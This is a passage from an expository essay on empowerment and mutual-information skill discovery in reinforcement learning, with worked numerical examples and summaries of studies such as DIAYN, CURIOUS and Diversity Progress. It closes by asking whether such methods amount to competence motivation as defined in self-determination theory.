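Here S₊ is the agent's state at a random later moment, and the discount factor γ sets how far ahead that moment usually is. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve from the same state:

𝔈_pot(s) = max over π of 𝔈_eff(π, s).

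A skill learner changes its policy π to increase effective empowerment. An empowerment seeker moves around using a separate policy that receives 𝔈_pot(s) as its reward in every state it visits.

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with two exits, one to a cupboard and one to a hub. The hub has eight exits, one back to the corridor and seven to rooms, each with an inner room behind it. The exits work in both directions and never fail. If each skill takes the agent through one exit, the agent can reach two places from the corridor and eight from the hub, so its empowerment is ln 2 = 0.69 nats in the corridor and ln 8 = 2.08 nats in the hub.

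From the corridor, the skill learner goes to the cupboard under one label and to the hub under another. Once it does both reliably, it has nothing left to gain. The empowerment seeker receives 0.69 per step in the corridor and 2.08 per step in the hub, so it walks to the hub. It stays there without using any of the exits because each room beyond has only two exits.

The difference between the two places shrinks if skills last longer. In the table below, a skill can stop after any number of exits from one up to the limit.

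| Most exits per skill | From the corridor | From the hub | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 places, 0.69 nats | 8 places, 2.08 nats | 1.39 |
| 2 | 10 places, 2.30 nats | 17 places, 2.83 nats | 0.53 |
| 3 | 17 places, 2.83 nats | 17 places, 2.83 nats | 0 |

With three exits per skill, the seeker gains nothing by leaving the corridor. Ji and colleagues found that the horizon also affects which places score best. They calculated potential empowerment on small grids divided by a wall with an opening. With a horizon of about one step, the opening scored well, but so did the middle of each half. With a horizon of about 19 steps, the highest values were around the opening, wherever they put it.

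They explain potential empowerment as a measure of how much time an agent saves by choosing the right skill. An agent that picks exits from the hub at random needs eight tries on average to reach a particular room, while one that picks the right skill needs one. The saving is ln 8 − ln 1 = 2.08, and they proved that potential empowerment always equals this saving when the number of states is finite. In another grid, where a key opened extra areas, the empowerment-seeking agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the space it could now enter.

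### What a fixed skill prior gives up

To reach a place's potential empowerment, an agent may need to use some skills more often than others, but most skill-discovery methods use all skills equally often. Ji and colleagues give an example with two skills and two outcomes. Skill 1 always produces outcome B, while skill 2 produces A half the time and B the other half. The best prior gives the reliable skill a probability of 60%, which yields 0.223 nats of mutual information, compared with 0.216 for equal use.

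That is a loss of only 3%, and it disappears if the labels are continuous, because the policy can then behave like skill 1 over 60% of the range of labels and like skill 2 over the rest. METRA and contrastive successor features already use continuous labels, so in theory their fixed priors cause no such loss.

Having too few labels matters more. With only two, an agent can reach 0.69 nats in either the corridor or the hub, so it couldn't tell from its skills that the hub is better.

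### Goals as skill labels

A skill label can also be a place to reach. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a designer gives the agent a target state g and rewards it for ending up close to that state. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this is the same variational lower bound as in skill discovery, with the goal as the label and a discriminator that nobody trains. This discriminator is a bell curve centred on the final state s_f:

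ln q(g | s_f) = −‖g − s_f‖² / (2σ²) + constant.

Variational intrinsic control and DIAYN belong to the same family but learn their discriminators. A fixed discriminator has an advantage at the start of training, when all the skills tend to end in the same area, because it rewards the agent for getting closer to each goal from the first trial. A learned discriminator can't yet distinguish the skills, so its reward does little to separate them.

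Choi and colleagues also tried versions in between, such as a discriminator that learns a separate spread σ for each part of the state. The penalty for missing a goal by 0.5 is 12.5 nats if σ is 0.1, but 0.125 if σ is 1. A large σ for the parts the agent cannot control lets it concentrate on the rest. They also borrowed a technique from goal-reaching, in which an agent that misses its goal learns as if the place it reached had been the goal.

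But somebody still has to choose the goals. If they are all nearby, the agent learns fewer skills than it could, and if many are out of reach, it ends up in the same place for several of them. Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Empowerment*, had the agent learn a box-shaped region of goals around its starting state. They chose the box to maximise

H(Z | s) + E[ln q(Z | s, S_f)],

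where the first term grows with the size of the box and the second falls if the agent misses its goals.

Suppose an agent can move up to five metres either way along a line, and σ is one metre. Widening the range of goals from five metres each way to ten adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the first term. But half the goals are now out of reach, and the misses lower the second term by an average of 2.08. The wider range is therefore worse until the agent learns to travel further.

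For longer journeys, the researchers stacked several such policies. The lowest chooses ordinary actions, and each higher one chooses goals for the one below. If each policy makes at most n decisions, k policies can plan up to nᵏ steps ahead without any of them having to learn a long sequence of decisions.

In the largest test, a simulated ant learned to reach goals anywhere in an area of 800 by 800 units, some of them over 13 minutes' walk away. Levy and colleagues give 4 by 4 for DIAYN's ant and 30 by 30 for DADS, which covered that area only partly. They also ran a version of DIAYN on two of their smaller tasks that their own method had solved, and it solved neither. Their method needs a model of how the environment responds to actions, and its boxes suit open ground much better than, say, the space of possible images.

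### A discriminator that keeps up with the skills

Levy later argued for a simpler explanation of why mutual-information methods had found so few skills. The discriminator is trained to recognise the agent's current skills, but it is also used to score changes to them. In the lamp example, suppose the discriminator assigns 90% probability to skill 1 when lamp 1 is lit and to skill 2 when lamp 2 is lit. If the agent considers switching the lamps, so that each skill lights the other one, the new skills are still perfectly distinguishable and have 0.693 nats of mutual information. The old discriminator, however, scores them at ln 2 + ln 0.1 = −1.61. This score is a valid lower bound on the mutual information, but it is so loose that it discourages the agent from changing its skills.

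Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, therefore added the parameters of the policy being evaluated to the discriminator's inputs. Because a policy network has many parameters, they varied one at a time and trained a separate discriminator for each. They tested the method in simple two-dimensional worlds, with skills lasting seven steps. The table gives the information achieved, in nats.

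| World | New method | Same method without the extra input | Variational intrinsic control | DIAYN | Contrastive successor features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, agent sees its position | 8.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| The same with random numbers added | 7.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Room, agent sees an image | 5.7 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| The same with a noisy background | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
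| Crossing of two hallways, image | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Room with an object to push, image | 6.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.1 |

In the first room, 8.0 nats is equivalent to about 3,000 distinguishable skills. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative numbers mean that an agent's discriminator was too poor to measure its skills, not that it had none. The comparison is also a little unfair to contrastive successor features, whose policy does not maximise mutual information.

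Even so, these results weaken the argument that mutual information alone cannot produce skills that move an agent over long distances. The labels were continuous, so the reward had no fixed upper limit, and the agents spread out over most of the space they could reach. However, these environments are much simpler than the ant environment, and the method requires a lot of computation and a model of the environment.

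Both of Levy's methods increase effective empowerment. The agents learned skills for many starting points, but had no reason to prefer one starting point to another.

### Traps and dead ends

Agents with the two aims also treat irreversible outcomes differently. Suppose an agent in the hub has eight skills, one for each exit, but a quarter of attempts end in a pit, whichever skill the agent uses. An observer who finds the agent in the pit learns nothing about which skill it used. The mutual information between skill and outcome therefore falls from 2.08 nats to 0.75 × 2.08 = 1.56, so a skill learner has a reason to avoid the pit.

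Now suppose there is no pit, but each exit leads to a separate room and locks behind the agent. An observer can still identify the skill from the room, so the information is 2.08 nats, the same as if the doors stayed open. The skill learner is therefore not penalized for being locked in. Ji and colleagues use this kind of world in a proof about the largest possible information. Each of K skills ends in its own inescapable state, and together the skills achieve γ ln K, the most that K labels allow under the paper's discounted measure.

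A method that rewards every step, as DIAYN does, might even favour the locked rooms, because an agent that cannot leave cannot be mistaken for one using another skill. In real experiments, some agents learned skills that consisted of falling over in recognisable ways, which is a mild example. The program usually returns the agent to its starting point after each episode, so getting stuck does not limit what it can do in the next one. A dead end that cuts the episode short does reduce the agent's reward, as falling did for the hopper, but not because the agent has lost options.

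An empowerment seeker avoids both the pit and the locked rooms, where its potential empowerment would be zero because its actions would make no difference. With γ = 0.9, waiting in the hub forever is worth 2.08 / (1 − 0.9) = 20.8, and entering a locked room gives up all later reward.

The seeker does not avoid all irreversible acts. It would go through a one-way door from the hub to a hall with 20 exits, because the hall's empowerment is higher, at ln 20 = 3.00. Nearby dead ends do not lower its one-step score either. A hub with eight doors that lock behind the agent scores as well as one with eight ordinary doors, although the seeker would never go through the locking doors. It might protect a vase, but only to keep the option of breaking it, since a broken vase cannot be mended.

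The seeker may also fail to recognise a dead end if positions are continuous. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, point out that, without noise, K skills score γ ln K if their paths never meet, however close the paths are. An agent stuck at the end of a maze could therefore score as highly as one in the hub by making K slightly different movements. They solve this by adding a fixed amount of noise to the agent's actions, so that paths close together overlap and count for less.

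Garg and colleagues tried to measure potential empowerment from existing recordings, which show what an agent did but not which skill it was trying to use. Their program generates a set of skills and uses the recorded steps to estimate where each skill would lead. It then adjusts the skills to make them more distinguishable, while penalizing actions unlike those in the recordings. The resulting maps of empowerment looked sensible. Adding the estimates as an extra reward also improved exploration in later goal-reaching tasks.

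### An agent that looks for better starting places

Gregor and colleagues had left the search for better starting states to later work. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues carry out this search with two policies. The first, the skill policy, learns by a modified version of contrastive successor features, which evaluates skills by where they lead over many steps instead of one. Ji and colleagues score a state by drawing several skill labels and averaging the skill policy's expected reward from that state under each one. In theory, this average is a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment. The second policy, the potential policy, receives the average as its reward.

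Each training episode starts with the potential policy, then switches to a randomly drawn skill, which begins wherever the potential policy has taken the agent, so the agent practises its skills in the places it has come to prefer. When the researchers trained the two policies separately, the skills were still good from the original starting point, but the potential policy no longer found good places consistently. Scoring places this way can underrate a promising place because the agent has hardly practised there.

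They tested the method on an ant in a walled arena, first considering all 42 numbers that describe the ant and a ball. The potential policy moved the ant to the middle and kept it there, and the skills then took it in different directions. When they considered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball, and its skills kicked the ball in different directions. In a third test, a robot gripper moved behind three cubes in a corner, and its skills knocked them around. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing and then spending power, because the estimated empowerment rose while the potential policy ran and fell once a skill began.

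The hardest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. After a billion steps, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, while the best earlier method based on intrinsic exploration reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. It collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Early in training it also built a shelter from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night.

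Klyubin and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that an agent maximising empowerment would avoid being eaten, and here one did so in a fairly complicated world. Its behaviour went beyond survival, since an agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to defend itself but did not learn the more complex crafting.

However, the designers had counted only the agent's inventory as an outcome, because they didn't want it to seek precise control over its own health, which could include a skill for getting hurt. Measuring control over possessions favours collecting things, so this choice probably explains part of the result. Some such choice seems hard to avoid. When the program scored the ant's skills relative to their exact starting state and counted all 42 numbers, the ant learned tiny movements that had high information but produced no meaningful behaviour.

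### Three ways to measure open options

One measure of how open an agent's options are is the number of states it can reach. Empowerment also accounts for how reliably the agent can reach them. A third measure is how well the agent could do on average if it were given a random reward function and acted optimally. Alexander Turner and colleagues call a version of this *power*. They showed that, under certain symmetry assumptions, optimal agents tend to prefer situations with many future options.

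The table compares the measures over one step. For the last column, each outcome has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent knows the rewards before it acts.

| Place | Reachable outcomes | Empowerment (nats) | Average attainable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Room where any action leads to one of eight places at random | 8 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Corridor with two reliable exits | 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
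| Landing with four exits, each reached on 75% of attempts | 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Hub with eight reliable exits | 8 | 2.08 | 0.89 |

A failed attempt on the landing is equally likely to lead to any of the other three exits. Counting outcomes gives the random room as high a score as the hub, although the agent has no control in the random room. The other two measures avoid this mistake but give different results for the landing. Empowerment is lower there than in the corridor because the landing's exits are unreliable, while average attainable reward is slightly higher because there are more chances that one exit leads to something good.

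*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that the average reward of the best skill is at least about half the information that the skills achieve, if the reward of each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of outcomes. For eight reliable exits, ignoring time spent in the hub, this lower bound is 1.03, while the actual average is 4.03. The bound is therefore quite loose, and it does not determine which of two places is better.

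Ji and colleagues also show that high empowerment can fail to be useful. In a continuous world, an unlimited number of distinguishable skills can fit in a tiny region, where any reward that changes gradually is almost the same for all of them. High empowerment may also not help at all if the rewards that matter depend on things the agent's skills do not affect. They consider their result a partial answer to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that empowerment is useful for a wide range of goals.

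The disagreement matters more when one agent protects another's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* considers a robot that helps a person without knowing the person's goal. It uses Heitzig and Potham's measure of attainment, which is based on how likely the person would be to reach each possible goal if they tried. It also defines *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens. High attainment guarantees a minimum amount of revelation, and revelation cannot exceed the person's empowerment. However, high empowerment does not guarantee high revelation, nor does high revelation guarantee high attainment.

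For example, suppose a person has three steps to reach one of four goals. A robot can either help them do this or give them a board with seven switches that do nothing useful. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8³ = 512 different histories and an empowerment of 6.24 nats. With the robot's help, the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which allows only 13 histories and an empowerment of 2.56 nats. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment will therefore give them the board, even though they then can't reach any of their goals.

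A different problem with maximising revelation is that it doesn't ensure people get what they want. Suppose a machine gives a person whichever of two things they ask for 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise. If someone swaps its buttons, an observer can still infer the person's goal as well as before, so revelation stays at 0.62 nats, but the person never gets the thing they want. Such a swap is harmless for an agent learning its own skills, as with the two lamps.

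The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. Empowerment and revelation agreed on the best state 58% of the time. The rank correlation between empowerment and the guarantee based on attainment averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The same correlation applies to Turner and colleagues' measure, average attainable reward, if one outcome chosen at random is worth 1 and the others nothing, because it then ranks the states in these environments in the same order as attainment does. The simulations left out useless switches and swapped buttons, which favours agreement between the measures.

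## Whether skill discovery amounts to competence motivation

An agent that keeps many options available is not necessarily getting better at anything. An agent with twenty perfectly distinguishable skills can keep earning the maximum reward without learning another. Whether either agent has a motive for competence depends on what competence means, and psychologists have defined it in several different ways.

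### Four facets of competence

In *Why Self-Determination Theory Needs Computational Modelling* (2024), Sebastian Deterding and three co-authors analysed how the main texts of self-determination theory define competence. They found four facets, which they called effectance, skill use, task performance and capacity growth, and stressed that these need not occur together.

In the version published in 2026, Deterding and colleagues illustrate this with video games. Players can enjoy the flashy effects of pressing a button while playing badly, or win easily and learn nothing. In very hard games, they can die repeatedly and still feel that they are improving. Deterding and colleagues also drop skill use from the list of facets in this version, leaving three.

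Lintunen and colleagues looked for existing reinforcement-learning methods that could express each of the original four facets as a formula. Most of these methods appeared in earlier sections. One that did not is Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals (RIG), in which an agent generates its own goal and earns more reward the closer it gets to it.

| Facet | What the person observes | Matching methods |
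|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action has consequences, intended or not | RIDE |
| Skill use | The situation offers an opportunity to use a skill | Learning progress, variational intrinsic control |
| Skill use | They are using a particular capacity | DIAYN |
| Task performance | They are doing well at something they set out to do | RIG |
| Task performance | They are performing at a level that takes skill | CURIOUS |
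| Capacity growth | Their skills are getting stronger | Learning progress, the playroom reward |
| Capacity growth | They have more skills than before | The playroom agent, variational intrinsic control |

Lintunen and colleagues want to make a verbal theory precise enough to test. They do not claim that people's minds run any of these algorithms. In an earlier draft of the paper, they also say that much current work on intrinsic rewards does not aim to explain the human mind. A match in the table therefore means only that a formula captures part of a definition, and some formulas capture less than others.

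### Checking the matches against the formulas

RIDE matches effectance well, because the agent gets reward for changes it caused, and gets less as they become familiar. But White thought interest depended on something new within something familiar, whereas RIDE's visit count favours whatever is newest.

Mutual information does not match effectance nearly as well. Suppose an agent has 20 skills and knocks down the same tower of blocks with each one. It has had a large effect, which would be enough to satisfy effectance motivation as White describes it. But an observer can't tell from the fallen tower which skill the agent used, so the agent's reward under DIAYN is ln(0.05/0.05) = 0.

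Variational intrinsic control fits the idea of an opportunity better. The agent learns a separate skill prior for each starting state, so it can learn which skills are worth using where. For example, an agent might be able to walk left, walk right or push. When it faces a door, pushing reliably opens the door, and the best prior gives each skill a probability of 1/3. In an open field, pushing makes the agent stumble left or right at random, and the best prior gives pushing a probability of zero.

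But people who like using a skill also look for chances to use it, as a pianist might try the piano in a hotel lobby. This agent has no reason to walk to the door, because its reward depends only on how recognisable a skill is from wherever the agent starts. The match is also more with the algorithm than with anything an agent did, since Gregor and colleagues kept the prior fixed when they trained labelled options on a grid.

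Lintunen and colleagues match the same method to a growing range of skills because of the second term in its reward, −ln p(z | s₀). Averaged over the skills, this term is the entropy of the prior, which is highest when the agent uses all its skills equally often. The term's value is fixed once the agent has drawn a skill label, so it can influence how often the agent chooses that skill in future, but not what the agent learns to do while using it.

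The reward also depends on the size of the agent's range of skills, not on whether that range is growing. An agent that has long had 20 equally likely, perfectly recognisable skills receives ln 20 = 3.00 nats each time it uses one. A second agent that has just gone from 10 such skills to 11 receives only ln 11 = 2.40 nats. If the reward measured growth instead, the second agent would receive ln 11 − ln 10 = 0.10 nats and the first would receive nothing.

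*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* points out that with labelled options, the range of skills cannot grow beyond the preset number. Implicit options have no such limit, but the agent still earns reward for the size of its repertoire. Lintunen and colleagues acknowledge that a learned prior may in practice collapse onto a few skills, which would shrink the repertoire.

Without its constant term, DIAYN's reward is ln q(z | s′), where s′ is the state the agent has just reached. The discriminator detects which skill is in use, but the policy never receives its prediction. The policy gets the skill label as an input, so it doesn't have to infer which skill it is using. Calling these skills "capacities" also stretches the word considerably, because lying on the floor in a recognisable pose counts as using one.

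DIAYN arguably has a better claim to match task performance. The RIG reward is

−‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖,

the negative of the distance between the agent's state and its goal g, measured in a learned summary φ. At any given moment, DIAYN's discriminator also associates each label with certain states, and the agent does better by reaching them. So it has a target of sorts under each label. The target shifts as the discriminator learns, however, and the agent had no part in choosing it.

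Mutual information fits growth in strength worst, and learning progress fits it best. Learning progress appears in the table twice, and Lintunen and colleagues also use it to explain how CURIOUS finds goals of suitable difficulty. They suggest that a formula covering several facets somewhat supports the theory's use of a single word for all of them.

### The case for a competence motive

The best argument for skill discovery rests on how little the agent needs to be told. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) adopts Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. DIAYN meets this criterion because it compares a guess with a label, and the calculation is the same whether the states describe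 legs, lamps or a pole on a cart.

The agent also has to control what happens, and sometimes has to wait for the reward. In one test, Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. Its skills had little space to differ in the hallway but could spread out in the room, so the agent learned to leave under its various skill labels, even though the first steps earned little reward. An onlooker might reasonably say the agent was heading for a place where it could do more.

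The resulting abilities are reusable. Baldassarre and colleagues, including Ryan and Barto, describe intrinsic motivations as a way for animals to build up knowledge and skills that later help them survive and reproduce. DIAYN agents likewise practise skills before they have a task to use them on.

Skill discovery might count as competence motivation even though the agent is not trying to become competent. Deci and Ryan say that children do not play in order to feel competent either, and a motive can have a function that differs from what the agent computes. If skill discovery reliably leaves agents more capable, one could say that the function of the reward is to build competence, just as the function of hunger is to keep an animal nourished.

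Deterding and colleagues use DIAYN to make a related point about people. Some psychologists have proposed that novelty is a need separate from competence, partly because questionnaire answers about the two form separate clusters. DIAYN agents learn organised skills from a reward for telling behaviours apart, and other agents visit new places even though they are rewarded only for learning progress. So a single mechanism might produce behaviour that psychologists now attribute to two needs.

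Lintunen and colleagues add that an agent must be able to tell its skills apart before it can be motivated by them, a condition not stated in self-determination theory. Skill discovery meets this condition, so it is stronger evidence that an agent has a prerequisite for competence motivation than that it has the motivation itself.

### Earning the most after improvement has stopped

The main argument against is that the agent earns nothing for improving as such. Deterding and colleagues wrote a small model that makes the difference precise. Let s(t) be a person's success at attempt t, from 0 to 1, and let C(t) be how far the attempt satisfies the need for competence. If competence means task performance, then

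C(t) = s(t),

and if it means capacity growth, then

C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1).

Under the performance equation, the easiest task is always the most satisfying, but under the growth equation, a task the person has mastered gives no satisfaction. The best choice is then the hardest task on which the person can still make progress, until another task offers larger gains.

DIAYN's reward behaves like the performance equation. The table follows one of an agent's 20 skills through six imaginary training sessions.

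| Session | Discriminator's probability for the true skill | DIAYN reward (nats) | Rise since the previous session (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 20% | 1.39 | 15 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.30 | 30 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.89 | 40 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.99 | 9 |
| 6 | 99% | 2.99 | 0 |

The agent receives the most reward in the last two sessions, when it has almost or entirely stopped improving. It would receive 2.99 again every time session 6 was repeated.

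A learning algorithm always pushes towards more reward, so the agent improves as long as something else decides what it practises. Suppose instead that the agent could choose between this finished skill, which earns 2.99, and another that would rise from 20% to 50% with practice. The unfinished skill would earn at most 2.30 in the near future, so an agent that went by immediate reward would stay with the finished one. A similar pressure makes a learned prior collapse, which is why Eysenbach and colleagues drew skills at random.

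The agent also has no preference for challenge, though the human standard is itself somewhat unclear. In 1985, Deci and Ryan wrote that intrinsically motivated people prefer tasks they have less than a 50% chance of succeeding at. In 2017, they wrote that people should succeed at the vast majority of what they attempt, with occasional harder challenges. A meta-analysis that Deterding and colleagues cite found that researchers had measured challenge in too many different ways to combine the results.

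Recent studies suggest that the easier a task is, the more people report that it satisfies their need for competence. Yet people freely choose very hard games and keep playing through repeated failure. Deterding and colleagues think the questionnaires may explain this mismatch, because they mostly measure task performance. In the three widely used scales they examined, they found only one statement about growth: "I have been able to learn interesting new skills recently."

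By the standard of those questionnaires, a DIAYN agent that has mastered its skills looks fairly competent. It corresponds to someone who agrees with "I feel capable at what I do" and disagrees with the statement about new skills. But Deterding and colleagues found that, of the versions they modelled, only growth fits the theory's larger claim that the need for competence leads people to increase their abilities. If that claim is central to competence motivation, a reward for recognisable skills leaves out the most important part, the growth of abilities.

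### Choosing skills by how fast they improve

An agent can be rewarded for recognisable skills and also choose which skills to practise based on its improvement. Lintunen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) combined the two in *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL*. Their agent learns each skill with DIAYN's reward, but instead of choosing skills at random, it favours those that are becoming easier to recognise.

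At each step, the program gives every skill an error. For the skill in use, the error is 1 − q(z | s), and for each of the others it is the probability that the discriminator wrongly gives to that skill. Diversity Progress is the fall in these errors between an earlier stretch of practice and the latest one, averaged over all the skills:

DP = (1/n) Σ [ earlier average error − latest average error ],

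where n is the number of skills. The program then makes the probability of choosing a skill proportional to e^(DP/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the agent favours progress. If one skill has a DP of 0.2 and another has 0, the agent is about seven times as likely to choose the improving one when T is 0.1, and about twice as likely when T is 0.3.

Suppose there are three skills, and the discriminator's probability for the skill in use rises from 40% to 70%. The error for that skill falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total error for the other two skills also falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The average error across all three therefore falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and DP is 0.2.

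Lintunen and colleagues average over all the skills so that the agent gets credit when practising one skill makes several easier to recognise. The formula does not seem to achieve this. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the total error is always twice the error of the skill in use, so DP equals 2/n times the rise in that skill's own probability. DP still measures progress, but only on the skill the agent is practising.

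They tested the method with 20 skills and five random seeds in each of three environments: a two-dimensional box, the half-cheetah and the ant. The distribution over skills did not collapse, though it did with the learned prior of variational intrinsic control. They conclude that Eysenbach and colleagues were too quick to blame learned priors in general. They suspect that the particular optimiser caused the collapse, but the choice of signal probably matters too. An agent that chooses skills by reward keeps practising one that is easy to recognise, whereas an agent that chooses by progress stops.

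A single run with five half-cheetah skills shows the hoped-for behaviour. The agent largely ignored one skill that was giving little progress. As the gains from other skills declined and this one began to improve, the agent practised it more, and the skill eventually caught up. Someone learning the piano might similarly put off a difficult piece.

The evidence that the method is faster comes only from the half-cheetah. After 100 rounds of training, Lintunen and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each of the 20 skills and plotted their average observations in two dimensions. The skills formed separate clusters earlier with Diversity Progress than with random choice, though both methods eventually produced them. This is a judgement from a plot, and the researchers say they lacked a good measure of diversity and chose their settings mainly by eye.

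That plot could also show "progress" in every episode after the agent had finished learning a skill, because the program in effect compared the end of an episode with its beginning. It compared averages 900 steps apart, each taken over about 100 steps, and a half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. Skills are likely to look alike at the start, when the body has hardly moved, and different by the end. Comparing the same parts of successive episodes would avoid this problem.

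Even with a perfect measure of progress, the agent's learning would not be open-ended, because it would have no way to create new skills. Once it had mastered all 20, every DP would be zero and it would choose among them at random, as in DIAYN.

### How people choose what to learn

People also seem to follow their own progress. In *Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning* (2024), Gaia Molinaro and colleagues had 175 people repeatedly choose their own goals and learn how to achieve them. They wanted to know whether people rely only on visible improvement in their results or also on *latent* learning progress, which people can infer from what they know about their actions and the environment. For example, someone who has just worked out how a lock functions has made progress even if the door is still shut.

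Molinaro and colleagues found evidence that latent progress influenced people's choices, both in the choices themselves and in the computational models fitted to them. Participants differed considerably, partly according to whether they had recognised that the task was hierarchical. Responding to latent progress is more sophisticated than Diversity Progress, where the agent responds only to changes in how well the discriminator recognises its skills.

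However, people apparently like both doing well and getting better. Deterding and colleagues describe an experiment by Ten and colleagues (2021), who let people choose freely among tasks in an online game and compared several models of their choices. The best-fitting model combined current performance, growth in performance and the reduction of uncertainty.

That makes the contrast with skill discovery less stark. A reward for being recognisable resembles people's liking for doing well, and Diversity Progress adds something like their liking for getting better. But in the human experiments, both preferences influenced what people chose to do, whereas the agent in DIAYN makes no such choice.

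### A training signal and a motive

The random draw of skills, the discriminator and the reward are all parts of DIAYN's training. After training, the program no longer computes the reward, and the skills need only the policy to run. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the discriminator for imitating an expert, but deleting it would not change the skills' movements. If a second policy then chooses among the skills, it does so to earn the reward for a task.

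A skill-discovery agent tends to restore lost skills only while it is still learning, because that tendency belongs to the policy, discriminator and learning algorithm working together. Suppose that 20 skills take an agent to 20 different places, and someone blocks a corridor so that two of them now end at the same spot. If the agent is still learning, the reward for those two skills falls from ln 20 = 3.00 to about ln 10 = 2.30 once the discriminator adjusts, and the agent will gradually separate them. If training has ended, the agent will keep walking to the same spot under both skills.

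To perform its skills, a trained policy only needs to have learned which actions earned reward for each label during training. It could in principle also estimate how recognisable its behaviour is and act to increase that, but the running and hopping that Eysenbach and colleagues observed do not show that it does.

Agents that choose their own skills and keep learning are better candidates. CURIOUS, for instance, divides its goals into N kinds and chooses kind i with probability

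p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|,

where LP is the recent change in its success rate, the sum runs over all the kinds, and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose a robot arm can reach, push and stack, and its success at all three has levelled off. Then its gripper wears down, and its success at stacking falls from 90% to 50% while the rest stays the same. With ε = 0.1, the agent will now choose stacking 93% of the time. It notices that it has got worse and goes back to practise.

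An agent with Diversity Progress would instead be less attracted to a skill that is getting worse than to one that is not changing, because the formula keeps the sign of the change. Lintunen and colleagues plan to test a version that ignores the sign, as CURIOUS does.

These agents' interest in practice also depends on the learning program running. If someone stops CURIOUS from updating its success rates, it will no longer respond to the worn gripper. The relevant difference from DIAYN is that, while the program runs, changes in these agents' abilities affect what they choose to do next.

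### What a desire for competence would require

Ryan and Deci describe competence as "a felt sense of confidence and effectance in action". No reward formula can show whether an agent feels anything. Deterding and colleagues expect felt and actual competence to correspond closely in people, because a feeling insensitive to real gains would have had little evolutionary use. That argument does not apply to a program whose reward somebody wrote. One can still ask whether such an agent wants to be competent, but philosophers disagree about what wanting is.

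In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder ties desire to learning. Roughly, an agent desires something for its own sake if representing it as being the case helps produce a reward signal that drives learning. Desires usually make people act and feel pleasure, but the theory doesn't define desire by either effect.

DIAYN comes close to meeting this condition during training. The discriminator predicts which skill produced a state, the program turns that prediction into reward, and the reward changes the policy. It is debatable whether the prediction is a representation in Schroeder's sense. The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. Barto and his colleagues place the source of reward inside the animal's head, and Aubret and colleagues likewise place the part of a machine that computes reward inside the agent. On this view, the discriminator is part of the agent. If the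 agent is only the policy network, it has no reward signal of its own.

Even on the generous reading, the agent would desire only to be recognisable. To desire competence, it would need to represent its own ability, and to desire mastery, it would need to represent that ability as growing. Diversity Progress and CURIOUS both calculate something of this kind, but they use it mainly to decide what to practise, and they still reward individual actions for recognisable states or successful attempts. When learning stops permanently, the reward signal stops too, and on Schroeder's theory the trained policy would have no desire left.

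A functional view identifies a desire by the role it plays, whatever produces it. A desire for competence would lead an agent to seek chances to practise, choose actions because it expects them to improve its abilities, and try another way when one fails. This desire would not need a reward signal, so a policy that had finished training could have it if it behaved in these ways under a wide enough range of conditions.

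DIAYN's trained policy does not show competence motivation, since it carries out whichever skill its input label specifies. CURIOUS shows part of it when it returns to stacking in response to recent changes in its success rate, but it has no model of how practice would help, and it relies on its designers to divide its goals into kinds. A stronger candidate would be an agent that opened doors badly, went looking for doors without being given a label or a task, and tried a different grip when the first one kept slipping.
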